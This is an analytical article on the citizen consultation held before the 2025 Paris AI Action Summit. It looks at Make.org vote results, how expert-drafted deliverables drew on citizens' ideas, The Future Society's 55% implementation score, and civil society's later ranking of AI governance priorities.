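Make.org's results page gives scores for four popular ideas. Monitoring AI's expansion and better defining its role in society came first, with 86% in favour, followed by harmonising ethics and global governance (85%), safeguarding democracies (84%) and strengthening legal frameworks (81%). Although the third idea's full title is "Leverage AI to safeguard democracies", its 13 proposals in Make.org's final report are mostly about protection from AI, such as fighting AI-generated fake news and staying vigilant about facial recognition.

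Participants labelled stronger laws "Realistic" least often of the four, at 22%, compared with 28% for monitoring. The label was optional, so this only weakly suggests that they doubted governments would act.

The 56 proposals on using AI for administrative procedures, the largest group, were controversial. People suggested simulators to show which benefits someone could claim, real-time tracking of requests, and help with paperwork for the self-employed. Olivier's proposal to use AI to simplify all administrative procedures and rules split the vote 43% to 43%. Participants also disagreed about bringing AI into school curricula (21 proposals) and using it to guide public policy and democratic processes (19).

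Make.org's report also contains a commentary on each of its six themes, separate from the participants' ideas. The commentary on the public interest says AI "can greatly simplify administrative procedures", a use that had divided participants. Another argues that strict regulation must be aligned with the pursuit of innovation and competitiveness. An official skimming the report could easily have mistaken these opinions for the public's.

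Axel Dauchez explained the results at the CESE event on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. According to the Conseil national du numérique, he said that participants were fairly favourable to AI in public services, including for medical diagnosis, but wanted it to support human decisions, not replace them. He added that they did not want AI to be used only to rationalise those services.

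This explains some of the strongest opposition, such as the vote against Paul's management and decision-making tools for hospitals. It explains other votes less well. Rose proposed using AI to help judges manage and apply sentences for repeat offenders, and 55% voted against it, although judges would still have made the decisions. Participants also split 40% to 40% over AI tools to help students revise, which hardly involve a decision that AI could take away from people.

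A simpler reading is that participants much preferred rules for AI to uses of it. Only three of the 15 popular ideas are mainly about using AI: for health diagnostics, anticipating natural crises and gradually improving public services. Eight of the nine controversial ideas would spread AI or prepare people to work with it, and the ninth would stop its use altogether.

### How citizens' ideas became deliverables

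The joint report seems to have drawn mostly topics and levels of support from citizens, and mechanisms from experts. The Future Society called the experts' input crucial to developing "concrete, actionable recommendations". It also published an interim report, *Delivering Solutions*, based on contributions from 84 experts.

One contributor has described its part in more detail. In OpenMined's *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit*, the organisation, which works on ways to evaluate AI systems while protecting privacy, credits its submission with inspiring four deliverables:

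- global standards for auditing AI
- a report card on whether AI companies keep their commitments
- a shared testing framework for the international network of AI safety institutes
- an "AI Commons" to help citizens take part in designing AI

If that is right, a single organisation helped shape more than a quarter of the listed deliverables. Other experts may have suggested the same things, and an organisation can inspire a deliverable without writing it. But someone limited to 140 characters could not have described a testing framework.

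The table pairs some of the joint report's recommendations with the citizens' ideas on the same subjects, and gives the number of proposals behind each idea. The matches are approximate.

| Priority area | Recommendations | Popular with citizens | Controversial among citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global governance | Scientific cooperation on AI risks; a role for civil society and the Global South | Global ethics and governance (20) | None |
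| Standards for safe AI | Company report card; thresholds for oversight | Stronger legal frameworks (12); limiting AI to specific uses (27) | Stopping the use of AI (14) |
| AI education | Education and critical-thinking initiative; task force on labour disruption | Training in ethical use (17); managing effects on work (8) | AI in curricula (21); wider access to AI (10); job transition programmes (14) |
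| Environment | "GreenAI Leaderboard"; mandatory efficiency standards | Limiting AI's environmental impact (10) | None |
| Public interest | AI for health, climate action and combating disinformation | Health diagnostics (6); anticipating natural crises (5); safeguarding democracies (13) | Using AI on public interest issues (17) |

The joint report matched the citizens' views most closely on global governance. Participants had asked for IPCC-style reports, and scientific cooperation on AI risks is a reasonable way to produce them. On the environment, the experts responded to a general worry about energy use with a ranking and a set of standards. Some participants had wanted to go further and halt AI's development if it became too harmful.

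Education fits less well. The citizens' popular ideas in that row are based on 25 proposals and the controversial ones on 45. Participants agreed on teaching people to understand AI's risks and biases, but not on putting AI into classrooms or making it free for everyone. The heading "Universal AI Education" would cover both an initiative centred on critical thinking, which participants could be said to support, and one that gave AI tools to schools, which they could not.

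Some popular ideas became less visible in the merger. The Future Society's summary of the joint report does not mention protecting personal data or artists' work, both of which participants had supported. It does keep their general caution, describing a preference for AI where its value is clear and its risks are manageable.

At the CESE, Constance de Leusse said the first finding was that experts and citizens agreed on most aspirations and solutions, and that this showed citizens had good instincts. The agreement on aspirations is believable, but agreement on solutions is harder to establish because the public never voted on the 15 deliverables. Someone who voted for stronger laws might well have liked a company report card, or thought it a poor substitute for a law.

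### The 55% assessment

After the summit, The Future Society assessed how well it had met these demands and concluded that it had implemented 55% of the recommendations. The organisation's own site, on the page The Future Society's *International AI Governance*, lists the assessment as *Did the Paris AI Action Summit Deliver on the Priorities of Citizens and Experts?*

Completing eight of 15 deliverables would give 53% and completing nine would give 60%, so the figure must involve partial credit, weighting, rounding or a different list of items. Its meaning therefore depends on what earned credit. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire et al., 2025), written by staff of The Future Society and the think tank Renaissance Numérique, gives three examples of initiatives through which the summit "partly addressed" gaps in AI governance: the CurrentAI Foundation, observatories that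 study AI's effects on work, and the AI Energy Score Leaderboard.

Two of these closely resemble measures the joint report had called for, but the match is only partial. A leaderboard lets buyers compare the energy use of AI models, but it does not impose the mandatory efficiency standards that the joint report also called for. Observatories can track disruption to jobs, whereas the joint report had called for an international task force to address it. All three initiatives were new in February 2025, so the assessment could credit the summit with launching them but not with any results.

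The main gaps were corporate accountability and risk thresholds, which would define when an AI system is dangerous enough to require action. In the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, participants noted the voluntary commitments launched at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. The report card was meant to check whether companies had kept their commitments, which goes much further than noting them.

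A single percentage doesn't show this difference. If every deliverable counted equally, a summit that did everything except set thresholds and publish the report card would score 87%, even though both omissions concern control over AI, which participants had supported most strongly. The Future Society was also marking the summit against recommendations it had helped write. It knew well what each one meant, but an independent assessor might have given less credit for a launch, or more for a partial match.

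Two figures for "citizen support", 68% and 77%, have circulated with the assessment. Neither is among the four scores on Make.org's results page. They most likely come from the charts in Make.org's final report, which break down the votes on each idea. If so, they are shares of the votes on a group of proposals, not of citizens, and they measure support for the participants' own ideas, not for a deliverable that experts later built on the same subject.

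### Whether the consultation changed anything

The summit could have delivered all 15 items even if the consultation had influenced none of them. In the September 2024 launch notice, the organisers asked experts to write about "the Summit's key themes", so France had chosen those themes before anyone voted. Contributions on those themes were always likely to resemble the summit's outcomes.

At least one summit outcome clearly came from elsewhere, although it looks like just the kind of scientific cooperation that the consultation's participants and experts wanted. *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, from the British technology trade association techUK, puts the International AI Safety Report first among the summit's main developments. Governments had agreed at Bletchley Park to commission that report, ten months before the consultation opened.

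The origins of the public interest initiative are less clear. In the AI Action Summit's press kit, Bouverot announced a large-scale effort to make access to AI more equal worldwide. The press kit appeared after the December handover, so it does not show whether the idea came before or after the joint report.

A few statements by officials may reflect the consultation. Bouverot wrote in the press kit that "respondents" across the world wanted to be included in the design and governance of AI, which is close to what the joint report recommended. She did not identify the respondents, and her team had run its own consultations, so she may have meant those. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital technology, spoke at the CESE shortly before Dauchez and de Leusse presented the findings. In the published record, which is not a full transcript, she praised the Café IA discussions and described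 workshops with elected officials, but did not mention the consultation.

Better evidence would be a draft that changed after December, or an official who credited the joint report with a particular measure. An unusual recommendation in the summit's outcomes would also help, because it would be hard to explain by coincidence. The company report card was one such recommendation, but the summit did not adopt it. Many people had been asking for the measures that did appear. On this evidence, the consultation probably added some support to plans that already had backing, and there is little sign that it put anything new on the agenda.

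The final public presentation came too late to change much. Renaissance Numérique (2025) reports that Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society presented the results to nearly 100 experts at an official side event on the morning of 11 February, the summit's last day. About 70 side events took place that day. CSIS observed that companies and investors were busy with business opportunities while everyone else seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit", and it was at this second summit that the results were presented. The digital rights organisation Access Now complained that organisers had invited only a few civil society groups to the main summit, especially from the global majority (countries outside the rich West).

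### The complaint about consultation

Six days before that side event, more than 40 civil society representatives, academics and experts published an open letter, Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI governance* (2025). They wrote that civil society's involvement too often stops at consultation, and that organisations are typically heard only after decisions have been made. More than 80 people had signed the letter by the day of the event.

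The letter's signatories praised the Paris consultation, saying it had "demonstrated once again the value of involving civil society". Their complaint was about AI governance in general. They wanted more open selection of participants, easier funding, and a duty to respond to contributions, with clear reporting on how policymakers had used them. The last demand applies directly to Paris, because the French state had made no such promise to the people who took part in the consultation.

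The signatories also wanted a permanent seat for civil society representatives. This would help organisations like their own more than it would help Maryline or Olivier, who belong to no delegation, whereas a duty to respond would help both.

The signatories wanted to know what happened after the consultation, and had not objected that too few people were consulted. The organisers' best defence, as The Future Society pointed out, is that no earlier global AI summit had involved so many people in its preparation. That is plausible, but there had been only two earlier summits in the series, and it doesn't address the signatories' concern.

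The results did have a clear use after the summit, but for civil society rather than governments. At the side event, 61 participants built on the consultation's findings to propose ways to fill gaps in AI governance. Jeanmaire and colleagues reduced their suggestions to ten priorities and asked civil society organisations to rank them between 15 and 25 February. A first place earned ten points, a second place nine, and so on. The 44 organisations that replied put legally binding "red lines" against certain high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems first, with an average of 7.25 points, and independent audits with penalties second, with 6.52. Sustainability, equity and labour protections came ninth, with 3.57.

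The two leading priorities resemble what the summit had left out, so the consultation helped civil society keep pressing for it. But it was the 44 organisations that ranked the priorities. Jeanmaire and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is modest and can't represent all of civil society, yet they conclude that the priorities provide "a clear mandate for AI governance" and thank the 11,000 citizens for their insights. Those citizens had voted for stronger laws and for limits on where AI is used, which is some support for red lines, but nobody had asked them to rank red lines above protections for workers or the environment.
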